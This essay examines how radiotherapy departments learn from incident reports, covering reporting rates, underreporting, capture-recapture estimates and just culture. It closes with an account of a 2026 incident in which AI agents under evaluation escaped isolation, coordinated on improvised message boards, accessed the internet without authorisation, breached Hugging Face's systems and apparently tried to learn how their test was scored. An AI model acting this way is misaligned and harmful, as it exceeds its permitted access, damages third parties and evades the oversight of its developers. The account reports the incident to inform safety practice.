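Good codes make errors easier to count, but treatment gets safer only if clinics then change how they deliver it. National schemes seldom find out whether clinics do. A single department can find out more easily, because the people who file reports work alongside those who rewrite the procedures, and many of them stay long enough to see whether an error recurs. A few departments have published their experience over periods of 1 to 15 years.

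### Two programmes that began in 2007

The most promising results come from the Mayo Clinic in the United States. From 2007 to 2015, its brachytherapy practice encouraged staff to report every departure from standard procedure, including low-risk ones. A committee from several professions identified the root causes of each event and scored its risk. The practice used these findings to change its procedures and told all staff about relevant events to prevent repeats. *Patient safety is improved with an incident learning system* (Deufel, McLemore and colleagues, 2017) reports 2,238 events in 5,258 procedures. Deufel later presented the work to other medical physicists in *Incident Learning System in Brachytherapy* (2019).

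Staff submissions rose from 0.12 per procedure in 2007 to 1.55 in 2011, then held steady until 2015. With participation stable, the risk of a dose error or a breach of radiation safety policy fell by 60%, and high risk scores became 70% less frequent. Events caused by poor communication fell by 60%, and those caused by badly written procedures fell by 59%.

These results are more convincing than most because the reporting rate stayed steady. If staff had reported more trivial events over time, serious ones would have become a smaller share of the total even if their number had not changed. The causes that declined are also ones a practice can fix without outside help.

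The submission rate is hard to interpret, though. If the practice did about the same number of procedures each year, 1.55 submissions per procedure would mean about 4,500 submissions between 2011 and 2015, twice the number of events recorded in all nine years. A submission was evidently not the same as an event, so a stable submission rate does not prove that staff kept reporting the same share of their errors. The committee may also have changed how it scored events over time, since reviewing hundreds of harmless deviations may make them seem less risky.

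The Ottawa Hospital in Canada also started a programme in 2007, covering its whole radiotherapy department. Staff delivered 345,792 treatments in the five years to December 2011, and 0.7% of these had a reported event, according to AuntMinnie's *Learning from errors boosts QA in radiation therapy*. That is about 2,400 events, and the rate is close to the recent British one. Staff investigated every report, discussed the cases at a weekly meeting, and told the department what had improved as a result. The number of events that were more than minor declined.

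AuntMinnie's *Incident learning lowers radiation therapy errors* reported that, after reviewing its first results, the department moved staff to the parts of the process where errors were more likely and aimed its quality checks at weaknesses in treatment preparation. The department also found that between 70% and 80% of events each year involved a standard procedure that was missing, inadequate or not followed precisely. Errors were more common on treatment machines that were used for many parts of the body or staffed by people who rotated regularly. The share of events that began in work planning rose from 2.9% to 11.6%, and the researchers suspected that staff were making mistakes when they copied set-up instructions by hand from the plan into the computer.

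Ottawa also found that new software and equipment usually brought a burst of errors, which faded as staff gained experience or the safety team fixed the causes. This makes it harder to attribute the department's improvement to its reporting system, since errors that fade as staff get used to a machine would have faded anyway.

### A fall that nobody could explain

Two hospitals in south-western Sydney under one radiotherapy management have published a longer series. Smith, Wallis and colleagues (2020), in *Quality management in radiation therapy*, analysed 1,727 reports from May 2004 to June 2019. Managers graded each event, recommended preventive action and discussed the results with staff every month. The reporting rate fell from an average of 6 per 1,000 attendances in 2005–2011 to 2 in 2012–2018. Reports peaked at 251 in 2006 and fell to 43 by 2013, although the number of patients grew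 by about 5% a year.

Smith's team wrote that the reason for the fall was unclear. They suggested better technology and quality checks, problems with the reporting system itself, or a change in staff's willingness to report. The rate alone is therefore not enough to conclude that treatment had become three times as safe.

The dates make it difficult to choose between these explanations. The department replaced its paper forms with an electronic system in December 2011, which is also where the researchers divided the series. The total could therefore have fallen because staff found the new form harder to use or easier to ignore. In 2013 the department began taking images before every treatment, which let staff find errors before the beam went on. Imaging alone should have turned many incidents into near misses without lowering the total, which includes both. Perhaps radiographers came to see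 corrections made from images as routine and stopped reporting them.

Severe events are probably too rare in these reports to show whether severity has improved. Nobody has reported an event of the highest grade since 2011, but only three or four reports, about 0.2% of the total, ever had that grade. If three events fell at random over 15 years, all three would land in the first half about one time in eight. The two highest grades together account for only about a dozen reports.

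Reports rose to 96 in 2017, from an average of 77 over the preceding few years. That year the department opened its incident review meeting to oncologists and physicists. Previously, the meeting had been for radiation therapists only. Smith and colleagues thought the wider meeting might have encouraged reporting. The department also introduced daily imaging for breast patients and an electronic treatment chart in 2017. About 10 of the 96 reports concerned the imaging and 5 concerned the chart. Without those reports, the total would have been about 81.

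### Why the comparisons are weak

None of these departments had a control, a similar department that did not adopt the system over the same period. A control would have been valuable because radiotherapy technology changed quickly. Between 2004 and 2019, the Sydney hospitals installed machines from a new manufacturer, changed their planning software and moved most patients from simpler beams to IMRT. Any of these changes could have added or removed errors.

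*Implementation and operation of incident learning across a newly‐created health system* (Schubert, Petit and colleagues, 2018) describes three Colorado departments in one new health system that adopted a common reporting system one after another. By the end of the study period they had used it for 23, 14 and 10 months. If all three had already been measuring errors in the same way, the team could have checked whether errors fell at each hospital after it adopted the system. But each had its own earlier reporting system, so there was no common baseline.

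Serious accidents are also too rare for one department to use as a measure of improvement. Researchers therefore use reports of smaller events, which depend on what staff choose to report.

A department can become safer and still collect more reports because, as with the British figures, the count depends on both how many events occur and how willing staff are to report them. ASTRO has cited estimates that voluntary reporting captures only about 10% of events. The lower this share is, the more easily a small change in it can hide a change in the number of events. If better procedures cut a department's events from 1,000 a year to 800 while a new form raises the share reported from 10% to 15%, its reports will rise from 100 to 120.

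Departments also set very different thresholds for what to report. The Mayo Clinic recorded about 43 events per 100 brachytherapy procedures. *Brachytherapy patient safety events in an academic radiation medicine program* (2017) describes another programme, which used the Canadian taxonomy and recorded 94 events in 4,967 brachytherapy fractions and 179 biopsies between January 2007 and August 2016, or about 2 per 100. The units differ somewhat, but hardly enough to explain a twentyfold gap. Mayo's staff reported minor deviations that other clinics would probably not record.

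*Learning in radiation oncology* (Crouch, Adamson and colleagues, 2024) studied two cancer centres in western Sydney that replaced paper forms with LIRON, an electronic system built into the software staff already used for patient records. After the change, reports rose from 298 to 361 in a year, or from 134 to 164 per 1,000 courses of treatment. The hospitals in south-western Sydney, which had also switched from paper to computer, averaged 64 per 1,000 courses over their whole series and 14 in the last five years. The gap between 164 and 14 doesn't mean that treatment in western Sydney was 12 times as dangerous.

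Crouch's team also surveyed staff before and after the change. The share who had filed a report in the previous year rose from 49% to 71%, and the share who thought the department had shown it could learn from reports rose from 24% to 46%. The share who had seen or suffered negative consequences from reporting also rose slightly, from 20% to 23%. The researchers cautioned that staff who liked the system may have been more willing to answer, that the second survey took place during the Covid-19 pandemic, and that only a fifth of the physicists answered the first survey, while all of them answered the second. The survey measures what staff think of the system, and they could feel better about reporting without patients being any safer.

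Publication adds another bias, because the people who ran these systems wrote most of the studies, and a department whose programme collapsed after a year has little reason to publish a paper about it.

### Measures that depend less on candour

Some measures are harder to distort than a total, though none is immune.

| Measure | Why candour affects it less | What can still distort it |
|---|---|---|
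| Number of serious events | Staff find a serious error hard to leave out | Few occur, and the people grading them may become more lenient |
| Events that reached patients | Treatment records and images often preserve a trace | Staff may learn to classify events differently |
| Repeat events | After the first event, the clinic knows what to look for | Staff may stop reporting a familiar fault |
| Completed actions | The department can count its own changes | A weak change counts as much as a strong one |

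A department can make up for the shortage of serious events by grading near misses by the harm they could have caused. In south-western Sydney, about 390 reports described events whose potential outcome fell in the two highest grades, compared with the dozen whose actual outcome did. Researchers looking for a trend would have had about 30 times as many reports to study.

The University of Washington has made the most use of this idea. Between 2012 and 2014 its staff filed 1,897 reports, about one per patient treated. At that volume, the total reflects the staff's diligence in reporting more than the danger to patients. Nyflot, Kusano and colleagues first measured participation and attitudes in *Metrics of Success* (2014). Zeng, Nyflot and colleagues then described the department's root cause analyses and two years of process improvements in *Best practices for safety improvement through high-volume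 institutional incident learning* (2016).

*Are we making an impact with incident learning systems* (Kim, Ford and colleagues, 2017) tested whether such improvements worked, using a "near-miss risk index" that runs from 0 (no potential harm) to 4 (critical potential harm). It covered the department's reports from March 2012 to December 2015 of near misses in total body irradiation, in which staff treat the whole body at once, often before a bone marrow transplant. A group from several professions had scored each report. Studying one procedure makes it easier to connect a particular change with what happened afterwards than comparing totals for a whole department. The scoring is the weak point, because the department's staff agreed poorly when they graded reports individually. Scoring as a group probably helps, but a trend in the index could still partly reflect a change in the group's judgement.

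One clinic has published unusually complete figures on errors that reached patients. It opened an online system, the Radiation Oncology Quality Reporting System (ROQRS), in September 2010, and *A real-time safety and quality reporting system* (2014) covers the period to January 2013. Staff made 298 entries over 60,168 fractions of external beam treatment and 955 brachytherapy procedures, and 108 of the entries described errors. Twenty-seven patients received inaccurate treatment, in 68 fractions (0.11% of treatments), and the dose never differed from the prescription by 5% or more. These figures show that the clinic was fairly safe, but without figures from before 2010 they can't show whether reporting made it safer.

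Counts like this can also change for other reasons. Staff in western Sydney recorded more actual incidents after LIRON was introduced. Crouch's team thought this was partly because training had taught staff to categorise reports correctly. For example, staff had previously recorded repeat images caused by human error differently.

The ROQRS clinic also counted repeat errors, which made up 22% of the total, or about 24. Staff had recorded a solution for 65% of errors, leaving about 38 with none on record. A clinic that tracks both figures can check whether errors repeat mostly because it didn't act on the earlier reports or because its solutions didn't work.

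The best information on actions comes from Colorado, where staff at the academic hospital filed 631 reports in 23 months and the department took more than 160 actions in response. Of these, 97 only raised awareness, such as by a presentation at a staff meeting. The other 63 changed something, and Schubert and colleagues sorted them by how reliably such changes prevent errors, using categories from the Joint Commission, which accredits American hospitals. Only 8%, or about five, were of the most reliable kind, such as physical stops or automation. Another 43% were checklists, reminders and similar aids, and 49% were new rules or training, which are the least reliable because they depend on someone remembering. Reporting only the total number of actions would have made the department appear to have done much more to protect patients than it had.

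A reliable change can produce direct evidence that it works. Eight reports at one clinic described beams delivered out of order. The clinic then hid any beams that a patient did not currently need, so that staff could not select them at the treatment machine. Later, somebody mistakenly scheduled a field from an old plan, with a reference image centred about 2 cm from the right point. Staff discovered the error because they could not activate the hidden field. Ford et al. judged that the clinic's other checks would probably have missed it.

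One case cannot show how often reporting prevents errors, but it avoids most of the problems with before-and-after studies. The reports led to the rule, and the rule stopped a specific error, so neither new equipment nor more candid reporting can explain the result. Such cases are probably the best evidence a single department can produce, and any department can collect them by recording which barrier caught each near miss and why that barrier exists.

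### Macrae's filing cabinets

Other hospital departments have struggled with reporting too. *How effective are incident reporting systems for improving patient safety* (Stavropoulou, Doherty and Tosey, 2015) reviewed 43 studies from across healthcare, published between 1999 and early 2014. It found some evidence that hospitals changed procedures after reports, but little evidence that patients did better as a result or that management or culture changed. In a doctoral thesis, Woodier found similarly limited evidence in other industries that learning from near misses had improved safety, and noted that people often assume a benefit because they believe near misses and accidents share causes.

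*The problem with incident reporting* (Macrae, 2015) blamed hospitals' problems with reporting on the way they had borrowed the idea from aviation. Advocates had promised that it would work like the "orange wire" example, in which an engineer finds a defective orange wire in one aircraft and every airline flying that type soon knows to check for it. Airlines could act this quickly because they had spent decades building teams that routinely investigated serious events and worked together on the repairs. Hospitals, which had no comparable history, copied the forms and databases and ended up with something closer to the 47 four-drawer filing cabinets of past investigations that British Airways had in 1989, most of which were of only historic value.

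Macrae wrote that "we collect too much and do too little". Hospitals encouraged staff to report everything and celebrated rising totals, and falls came to make up about a fifth of the 1.7 million events reported to the NHS. Airline investigators worry that too many reports will bury the important ones. Hospitals also kept adding fields to make reports more accurate, while airlines expect first reports to be wrong and use them mainly to decide what to investigate. In many hospitals, staff report to their own managers, who may filter bad news or use it to discipline people. In aviation, an independent safety team usually runs the system and answers directly to the board.

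*Incident reporting and patient safety* suggests that analysing a few events thoroughly is probably worth more than skimming many. *Limitations in learning* (2018) describes the usual method in brachytherapy as searching old reports and adding a check against similar events, and explains why this has not improved safety enough.

The criticism fits the international radiotherapy databases better than the departments described here. SAFRON collects reports but has nobody to investigate them. Ottawa's staff investigated every event, and Colorado's committee reviewed all new reports every two weeks and could start investigating a serious one as soon as it arrived. Still, half of Colorado's changes were rules or training, so prompt investigation doesn't guarantee a strong response. Macrae's advice to keep codes simple is harder to accept in radiotherapy, where clinics have learned which barriers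 fail by recording the steps where events originated and were detected. The advice makes more sense for the first report, which clinics in Montreal and Colorado already keep short, than for the investigator's record.

### The case for local learning

Stavropoulou and colleagues recommended that clinical teams own and lead reporting systems, and that hospitals define clearly what to report and make reporting part of a wider safety programme. Local teams understand the work, can change it quickly, and can tell the person who reported a problem what happened next. Crouch's results fit this, since the system's triage team included every profession, reviewed reports within 24 hours and sent monthly summaries to all staff. Even so, fewer than half of the staff who answered the second survey said that the department had shown it could learn from reports.

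Local ownership conflicts with Macrae's preference for independence. A small radiotherapy department can hardly set up a separate safety team, and an outside team might not understand why a planner chose a particular scan. In Colorado's workable compromise, a committee member who had no part in the event leads the discussion with the people who did. This takes some pressure off staff, unless the committee member is also their supervisor.

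Feedback also depends on what a hospital allows people to know. Staff at one Canadian hospital told researchers that privacy policies and a focus on severe outcomes could hinder learning, according to a summary by AHRQ, the US agency for healthcare research.

The Dutch healthcare inspectorate has tried to improve how hospitals learn from their own incidents. Dutch hospitals must report events that cause death or serious harm within three days of discovering them, and they send about 800 such reports a year. In 2012 the inspectors shifted their focus from what each hospital had learned from an event to how well it had investigated. They score each investigation from 0% to 100% on questions such as whether the team interviewed the patient or family, whether it asked "why" often enough, and whether the hospital plans to check that its changes work. Leistikow, Mulder and colleagues (2016) reported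 in *Learning from incidents in healthcare* that the average score rose from 64% to 78% between July 2013 and August 2015, across 1,675 investigations.

This score has an advantage over counting reports, because a hospital can't raise it by hiding events or reporting trivial ones. But three of the inspectors who ran the scheme wrote the article, and they acknowledged that nobody had yet proved an effect on patient safety. Hospitals may simply have learned to write what the inspectors wanted to read. Measures can also hinder learning. *Closing investigations* (2025), based on interviews with staff at six NHS organisations in England, found that a national policy's emphasis on targets such as closing incidents had constrained learning.

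The inspectors also saw that scoring investigations could make them miss a danger common to several hospitals. In one case they caught such a danger, when separate hospitals reported serious harm to infants after anaesthesia, and the inspectorate alerted the Dutch Society of Anaesthesia. They noticed the pattern because the same team read all the reports and remembered the earlier ones, but Leistikow and colleagues admitted that a regulator cannot rely on memory.

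## Why events go unreported

The Dutch inspectors could score only the investigations that hospitals sent them, and everyone who runs a radiotherapy reporting scheme faces a similar limit. Finding out how many events a scheme misses requires a search that doesn't depend on staff filing reports.

### Looking for the missing events

The cheapest way to study unreported events is to ask staff. *Evaluating incident learning systems and safety culture in two radiation oncology departments* (Adamson, Beldham‐Collins and colleagues, 2021) surveyed oncologists, physicists and radiation therapists in two linked Sydney departments, one of which later adopted LIRON. Of the 94 people who completed the survey, 46 had reported nothing in the previous six months. Of those, 34 said they had not noticed anything to report, and only one said they had chosen not to report. A survey can't uncover events that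 nobody noticed, and it can uncover events that staff noticed and kept quiet about only if they admit it.

Auditors can find some unreported events by reading patients' charts. In one American audit, reviewers identified 299 harm events among 770 Medicare patients discharged in October 2018, according to Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025). Investigators then asked the hospitals about 266 of these events and found that the hospitals' own systems had missed 49% of them. The status of another 16% was unclear.

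Other audits found far fewer matches. In a 2011 American study, reviewers using a chart-checking tool found 354 events, while the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had recorded only four, according to California Healthline's *Hospital Errors 10 Times Higher Than Previously Estimated, Study Finds*. Christiaans-Dingelhoff, Smits and colleagues (2011), in *To what extent are adverse events found in patient records reported*, compared 5,375 patient records from 14 Dutch hospitals with staff incident reports, formal and informal complaints, and legal claims. Reviewers found 498 adverse events in the records, but only 18 (3.6%) appeared in any of the other sources, including 10 that staff had reported.

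The Dutch staff had filed 353 incident reports about patients in the sample, but only 12 matched an adverse event. Staff often report departures from procedure, whereas the reviewers were looking for injuries caused by medical care, including unpreventable ones. The 3.6% figure therefore doesn't measure the share of mistakes that staff admit to. None of these audits focused on radiotherapy, and chart audits are poor at finding near misses, which may leave no trace in a patient's record.

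Radiotherapy's detailed electronic records are another source of evidence on unreported events. Software can search these records and verify the entries for every visit, as in *Developing an automatic treatment record review system for quality assurance*. A clinic could list every session in which the beam stopped early or staff overrode a setting, then check how many led to a report. Few such comparisons seem to have been published. This method would not depend on anyone's memory or honesty, but it would miss errors like Glasgow's, where the plan was wrong and the machine delivered it exactly.

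### Estimating the total from two lists

An audit will also miss some events, so its total is too low. Analysts can use capture–recapture, a method ecologists developed to count animals, to estimate how many events both the reports and the audit missed. Ecologists net some fish in a lake, mark and release them, and then net again. If a tenth of the second catch has marks, the first catch was probably about a tenth of all the fish.

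For two lists of events, the formula is N = n1 × n2 / m, where n1 and n2 are the lengths of the lists, m is the number of events on both, and N is the estimated total. In an invented example, a clinic's staff report 200 events in a year and auditors independently find 100, 40 of which staff also reported. Staff reported 40% of the events the auditors found. If they reported 40% of all events, the total is 200 × 100 / 40 = 500. The two lists contain 260 different events, which leaves about 240 that neither group recorded.

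*Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010*, which uses this formula, sets out four conditions for it. The sources must be independent, analysts must match cases correctly, every case must have the same chance of appearing on a list, and no cases may enter or leave the population. Radiotherapy events usually break the first and third conditions, because an obvious event is more likely than an obscure one to appear on both lists. The invented clinic could easily have had 1,000 events:

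| Type of event | True number | Staff reported | Auditors found | On both lists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Obvious | 200 | 120 | 60 | 36 |
| Obscure | 800 | 80 | 40 | 4 |
| All | 1,000 | 200 | 100 | 40 |

The bottom row has the same three counts as before, so the formula still produces 500, half the true number. If the analyst knew which events were obvious, they could apply the formula to each row separately and get the correct totals of 200 and 800. In practice, an analyst doesn't know everything that makes an event likely to be noticed.

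Lists also overlap when people pass cases from one to the other. A British clinic can easily send UKHSA the same description of an incident that it gave the inspectorate, and the second report would then provide no independent evidence. Jones, Hickman and colleagues (2014), in *Recapture or Precapture?*, compared this to setting aside some fish from the first net and adding them to the second catch. They used records of 192,551 English drug users from treatment services, arrests and probation. Four statistical models fitted the data perfectly, because each had as many adjustable terms as there were data points, but they gave totals from 288,000 to 927,000. The usual rule for choosing between models would have selected 927,000, which experts considered infeasible.

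The formula can also overestimate the total. *Optimizing efficiency and safety in external beam radiotherapy* describes an American department with two reporting forms: a named form with 22 items for more serious events, and an anonymous form with four items, called "Good Catch!", for minor ones. Few events should appear on both, so m would be small and the estimated total would be far too high. Analysts can't test for either problem directly with only two lists, according to *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country*. Where the same kinds of events tend to appear on both lists, a clinic can at least treat the result as a minimum.

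### Europe's rules and what clinics do with them

EU Directive 2013/59/Euratom requires member states to make hospitals record and analyse accidental radiation exposures, including potential ones. The European Commission funded a 24-month study, Medical Applications of Radiation – Learning from Incidents and Near Misses (MARLIN), to help countries apply this rule. In *Strengthening incident learning in radiotherapy practice*, Prieto, Kelly and colleagues (2026) analysed MARLIN's 172 survey responses from 28 countries. Professional societies sent 94 of the responses, clinics 55 and national authorities 23.

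All 23 authorities reported that their countries had written the directive into national law, but the laws differ widely. Sixteen had specific criteria for the "significant" radiotherapy events that clinics must report. Where countries set a threshold for the dose error over a whole course, it ranged from 5% to 25%. A clinic that gave a patient 12% too much radiation over a course would have to report it based on the dose alone in some countries but not in others.

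France recorded 621 significant events in external beam radiotherapy between 2018 and 2022, while 11 of the 23 countries studied recorded none. Some of the 11 may be small, but it is hard to believe that all 11 went five years without a serious error. The researchers thought the differences probably reflected reporting culture, resources and thresholds more than safety. The project's guidance recommends compulsory reporting of dose errors above 10%, whether the patient received too much or too little.

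About 90% of clinics had a way to tell departments what the reports showed, but some did so monthly and others once a year. Of the 32 professional societies that answered the question, 26 wanted information on significant events shared more systematically. Only four clinics took part in an international database. More clinics trained staff to report events (62%) than to analyse them (26%).

Respondents named fear of sanctions, lack of time and money, and poor feedback among the main barriers. Eleven of the 55 clinics said staff were reluctant to report because of possible disciplinary or economic consequences. The true number is probably higher, since whoever answers for a clinic may not know what its junior staff fear. The 55 clinics are also not a random sample, because project members and national societies chose which clinics to approach.

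### Who reports

Adamson's survey shows how much reporting differs between professions. Respondents could name more than one obstacle.

| | Radiation therapists (69) | Physicists (14) | Oncologists (11) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Filed a report in the last six months | 64% | 21% | 9% |
| Reporting takes too long | 33% | 7% | 45% |
| Don't know how to use the system, or don't understand it | 17% | 14% | 64% |
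| Fear of negative action against themselves or others | 20% | 21% | 0% |
| See no benefit in reporting | 6% | 7% | 0% |
| See no obstacles | 41% | 43% | 9% |

The 9% figure for oncologists represents one person, and only about a third of oncologists answered the survey. But oncologists commonly report less than therapists. Therapists probably report most partly because they see most errors, since they do the final checks and operate the machine. In ROSIS, radiographers at the treatment machine found more than half of all events.

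Underreporting by oncologists is especially serious because, as Crouch and colleagues noted, they may come across the more dangerous errors. These include a wrong prescription, treatment of the wrong side or a badly outlined target, which other staff often lack the training to recognise. After the department introduced LIRON and included oncologists in its review meetings, the share of reports from oncologists rose from none to 9%.

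The oncologists in Sydney did not mention fear, but they were asked only about negative action. *Physician attitudes and practices related to voluntary error and near-miss reporting* (2014), an earlier survey of 274 staff at four large academic centres, also covered embarrassment. Of the respondents, 97% agreed that they had a responsibility to report, but physicians were less likely than other staff to report minor errors and minor near misses. Physicians were also more worried about embarrassment, legal liability and getting colleagues into trouble. Respondents who were not embarrassed were 2.5 times as likely to report minor errors and 4.5 times as likely to report major near misses. This is a correlation, so people who report often may have become less embarrassed by doing it.

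Junior staff have different worries. *Psychological Safety and Use of Incident Reporting Systems* (Jung et al., 2023) studied one American radiotherapy department that used RO-ILS. It measured psychological safety, the belief that one can speak up without suffering for it. On a scale from 1 to 7, senior physicians scored highest, at 5.68, and therapists lowest, at 3.56. Physicians filed the fewest reports per person, while physicists and dosimetrists averaged 1.78 and therapists 1.35.

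In interviews, staff explained why the people who felt least safe reported most. "People are afraid to talk in person," one physicist said, and several staff found it easier to type a concern into a computer. One nurse used the system when she felt that nobody was listening. Physicians could tell a manager or the chief therapist directly, who might fix the problem without leaving a record that other clinics could learn from.

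That account is plausible, but the study can't rule out the simpler explanation that therapists and physicists see more errors. The study also left out 74 anonymous reports, more than a third of the year's 203, because nobody could tell which profession had written them. If frightened physicians filed many of those, the ranking would change.

### Four reasons for the same silence

Suppose four radiographers each catch a wrong couch position and don't report it. One worries that her supervisor will hold it against a colleague. Another is running 40 minutes late. A third thinks that catching such errors is just part of the job. The fourth reported something similar a year ago and never heard back. The clinic can't tell why each report is missing, and a promise not to punish anyone would help only with the first.

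The usual remedies for fear of reporting are written protection, anonymity, and sending reports to somebody other than the reporter's manager. Anonymity may prevent investigators from asking follow-up questions. The American department with two forms limits this problem by allowing anonymity only on the short form for minor events.

Time was the most common obstacle in the Sydney survey, named by 31% of respondents, against 18% for fear. LIRON tried to remedy this with a shorter form in software that staff already had open, but the share who said that reporting took too long still went from 31% to 35%. Perhaps staff were filing more reports, or perhaps time stood out more once other obstacles had shrunk. *Physicians want to learn from medical mistakes* (Garbutt and colleagues, 2008) found that 66% of physicians in an American survey said they would be more willing to report errors if it took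 less than two minutes.

Failure to recognise an event is the hardest cause to find in a survey, because people can't say what they overlooked. Chart audits are better at finding it. In an earlier American review, which the Inspector General published in 2012, hospitals had received no report of 86% of harm events. Staff had not thought 61% of all harm events were reportable, and another 25% were of a kind they usually reported but had not this time, according to *Most hospital errors unreported, HHS says*. In the later study, staff had not considered 46% of the missed events to be harm, according to Open Minds' *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half Of Patient Harm Events Among Medicare Beneficiaries*.

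Radiotherapy staff have a similar problem with definitions. Only 57% of Adamson's respondents felt they could always tell an incident from a near miss. In *Call to action*, Alamri, Almandhari and Huq (2025) surveyed 135 radiotherapy professionals in the Eastern Mediterranean and Turkey and found that 22.6% did not know what an incident learning system was. Just over a quarter said their clinic had logged no incidents in the previous year. Training with local examples should help such staff more than reassurance would. Software that flags unusual treatment records could find some events without relying on staff to recognise them.

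Staff who expect reporting to change nothing may be right. HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events* found that American hospitals investigated few of the harm events they recorded, and that even fewer led to safer practice. Only 5% of the staff in Sydney saw no benefit in reporting, but 11 comments criticised how the departments learned from reports, and some staff complained that reports disappeared into the hospital-wide system. Feedback is the obvious remedy, provided there is a change to tell staff about. In Garbutt's survey, 85% of physicians wanted evidence that their information would lead to improvements, and 84% wanted evidence that nobody would use it to punish them.

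### Does a promise not to punish raise reporting?

None of these surveys tested the effect of a promise on its own. Before LIRON, 83% of the western Sydney staff who answered the survey believed that their department had a no-blame culture, yet about half had not filed a report in the previous six months. Reporting then rose, and belief in the no-blame culture rose to 92%. But the department had introduced new software, compulsory training, quick review and regular feedback together, so it is unclear how much that belief contributed.

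The rise from 49% to 71% in the share of staff who had filed a report is even harder to interpret, because the first survey asked about the previous six months and the second figure covers twelve. Some of the increase may come from the longer period.

In *Healthcare Professionals' Culture Toward Reporting Errors in the Oncology Setting*, staff at a Saudi cancer centre chose from 11 measures that might encourage them to report. Nurses most often chose clear guidelines on what to report (114 nurses) and least often chose less blame (97). Less blame also ranked in the lower half for physicians and allied health staff, and both groups ranked education about the purpose of reporting first. The differences were small, and most staff probably wanted less blame as well.

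Staff also have to believe the promise that reporting won't be held against them. *Assessment of nurse's perceived just culture* found that 76% of nurses in a hospital in Qatar felt their mistakes were held against them. In western Sydney, the share of staff who had suffered or witnessed negative action after a report did not fall with the reforms. Staff may give more weight to what happened to a colleague than to the wording of a policy.

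A promise probably helps the minority who are afraid and does little for everyone else, much like the American legal shield. A hospital group could test this by making the promise to half its departments, changing nothing else, and comparing reporting rates a year later.

### Recklessness and just culture

Some critics object that a no-blame rule protects people who deserve blame. Suppose a radiographer regularly treats patients without checking the positioning images because he wants to finish early. If he could escape discipline by reporting himself, the rule would endanger patients and anger colleagues who do check the images.

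Supporters of a **just culture** reply that an organisation should treat honest error differently from reckless conduct. The planner who typed 220 instead of 200 made a slip, and punishing her would not prevent the next one. If the whole team has stopped reading settings aloud because the schedule leaves no time, managers need to fix the schedule. But someone who knows that a check has failed and treats the patient anyway has taken an unjustified risk and should answer for it. Prieto and colleagues recommended a written policy of this kind, which rules out action against reporters except for reckless or intentional harm.

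This answers the objection in principle. O'Connor also found better incident analysis and better safety in institutions with a just culture, although he acknowledged that much of the literature relies on self-reported data. In practice, it is hard to decide who was reckless. Managers tend to judge an action more harshly when it ends badly, and some of Adamson's respondents said that blame depended on whether the event had reached a patient, or on whether colleagues thought the person was lazy. Judging by outcome would make the Glasgow planner careless in one of the two miscalculated plans and merely mistaken in the other.

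A better test is whether the person knew about the danger and whether a colleague with the same training and workload might have done the same. Someone other than the person's manager should apply it, because the manager may be responsible for the workload.

Even a fair exception for recklessness will discourage some reports. A radiographer who skips checks is unlikely to report himself, so the report will probably come from a colleague. The physicians surveyed in 2014 were already worried about getting colleagues into trouble. A department can reduce this worry by publishing anonymous examples of how it has applied the rule. If staff see that the department almost never disciplines anyone for a slip, they have less reason to protect each other by keeping quiet.

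## AI incidents of 2026 and how they came to light

Radiotherapy schemes depend on somebody choosing to report a mistake, often their own. AI developers have an advantage because they usually keep logs of what an AI agent did, so they can find an incident without anyone admitting to it. Even so, most of the incidents that became public in 2026 went unnoticed for weeks or months, usually because nobody had looked at the right logs. For a reporting system, the important dates are when the event happened, when the developer learned of it, when the people affected heard, and when the public did.

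### Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets for other developers, during a test run by OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could hack, so it ran them with fewer safeguards than its products have. It intended each agent to work alone and without internet access, but agents found each other, shared their work on an improvised message board, and searched other companies' computers for help in passing the test. They obtained a limited amount of private data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the intrusion to 10–12 July.

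Hugging Face, the victim, noticed the intrusion before the developer, OpenAI, and announced it on 16 July. OpenAI's own security alert came on 19 July. Its investigators linked the agents to Hugging Face the next day, and on 21 July the company told both Hugging Face and the public.

OpenAI had earlier warnings. An agent left the first note for other agents on 12 May, during training. In late May an internal team saw an agent using a message board and found cases of unauthorized internet access. On 4 July heavy agent activity knocked out an internal server. Staff opened a security incident the next day, closed the weaknesses they knew of, rebuilt the server and resumed testing. The leaders handling that response did not know about the message board or understand what it meant. By 8 July the agents had built another message board, and two days later the intrusion began.

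In Glasgow, one good catch led the centre to discover an earlier overdose it had missed. At OpenAI, one team's observations from May did not reach the people who needed them in July. No outside database could have passed them on in time, but a working internal system might have.

OpenAI also had a safety barrier that it had not applied to these tests: automated monitors that read models' written reasoning during many training runs and most internal coding work. OpenAI estimates that its current monitors would have alerted security staff more than a day before the breach, but this is probably generous because it improved the monitors using what it learned from the incident. It now requires such monitoring whenever it trains or tests comparable models with tools. For the most severe alerts, staff should pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false.

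### Two accounts of the same event

On 26 August, OpenAI published a 37-page technical report, and two research organisations, METR and Redwood Research, published a 91-page analysis (Fortune, 2026). METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) counted roughly 1,200 agents on the main message board. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack.

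The two accounts differ on motive. OpenAI said a primary driver was that agents were trying to look up solutions online. METR concluded that the agents mostly wanted to find out how the test was scored, because they wrongly believed the scorer would check how they had reached each answer. Both traced much of the behaviour to tasks that may have had no solution. Of the 898 tasks, 198 had never been solved by any OpenAI model, and 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board during the incident were among those 198. A clinic would record the possibly unsolvable tasks as a contributory factor. Developers could check their own tests for such tasks, whichever account of the motive is right.

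The terms METR accepted limited what it could find. Two of its staff and one from Redwood spent six days at OpenAI, which set the dates they could examine and could remove any non-public information. METR stated that, except where its text noted otherwise, the removals took out nothing important to its conclusions. METR took no payment but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, which it valued at about $400,000. OpenAI was more open than the terms required. The first visit was meant to last two days, and OpenAI invited the researchers back twice, partly to fill gaps they had pointed out in the data.

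METR also acknowledged that its drafting decisions were influenced by the risk that a damaging analysis might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, though it stood by its conclusions. Anyone who investigates by invitation faces the same pressure. The investigation also excluded the earlier incidents in training and OpenAI's own investigation process, so only OpenAI has explained why the warning in May went no further. That is the most important question for anyone designing a reporting system.

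### Four developers and one evaluator

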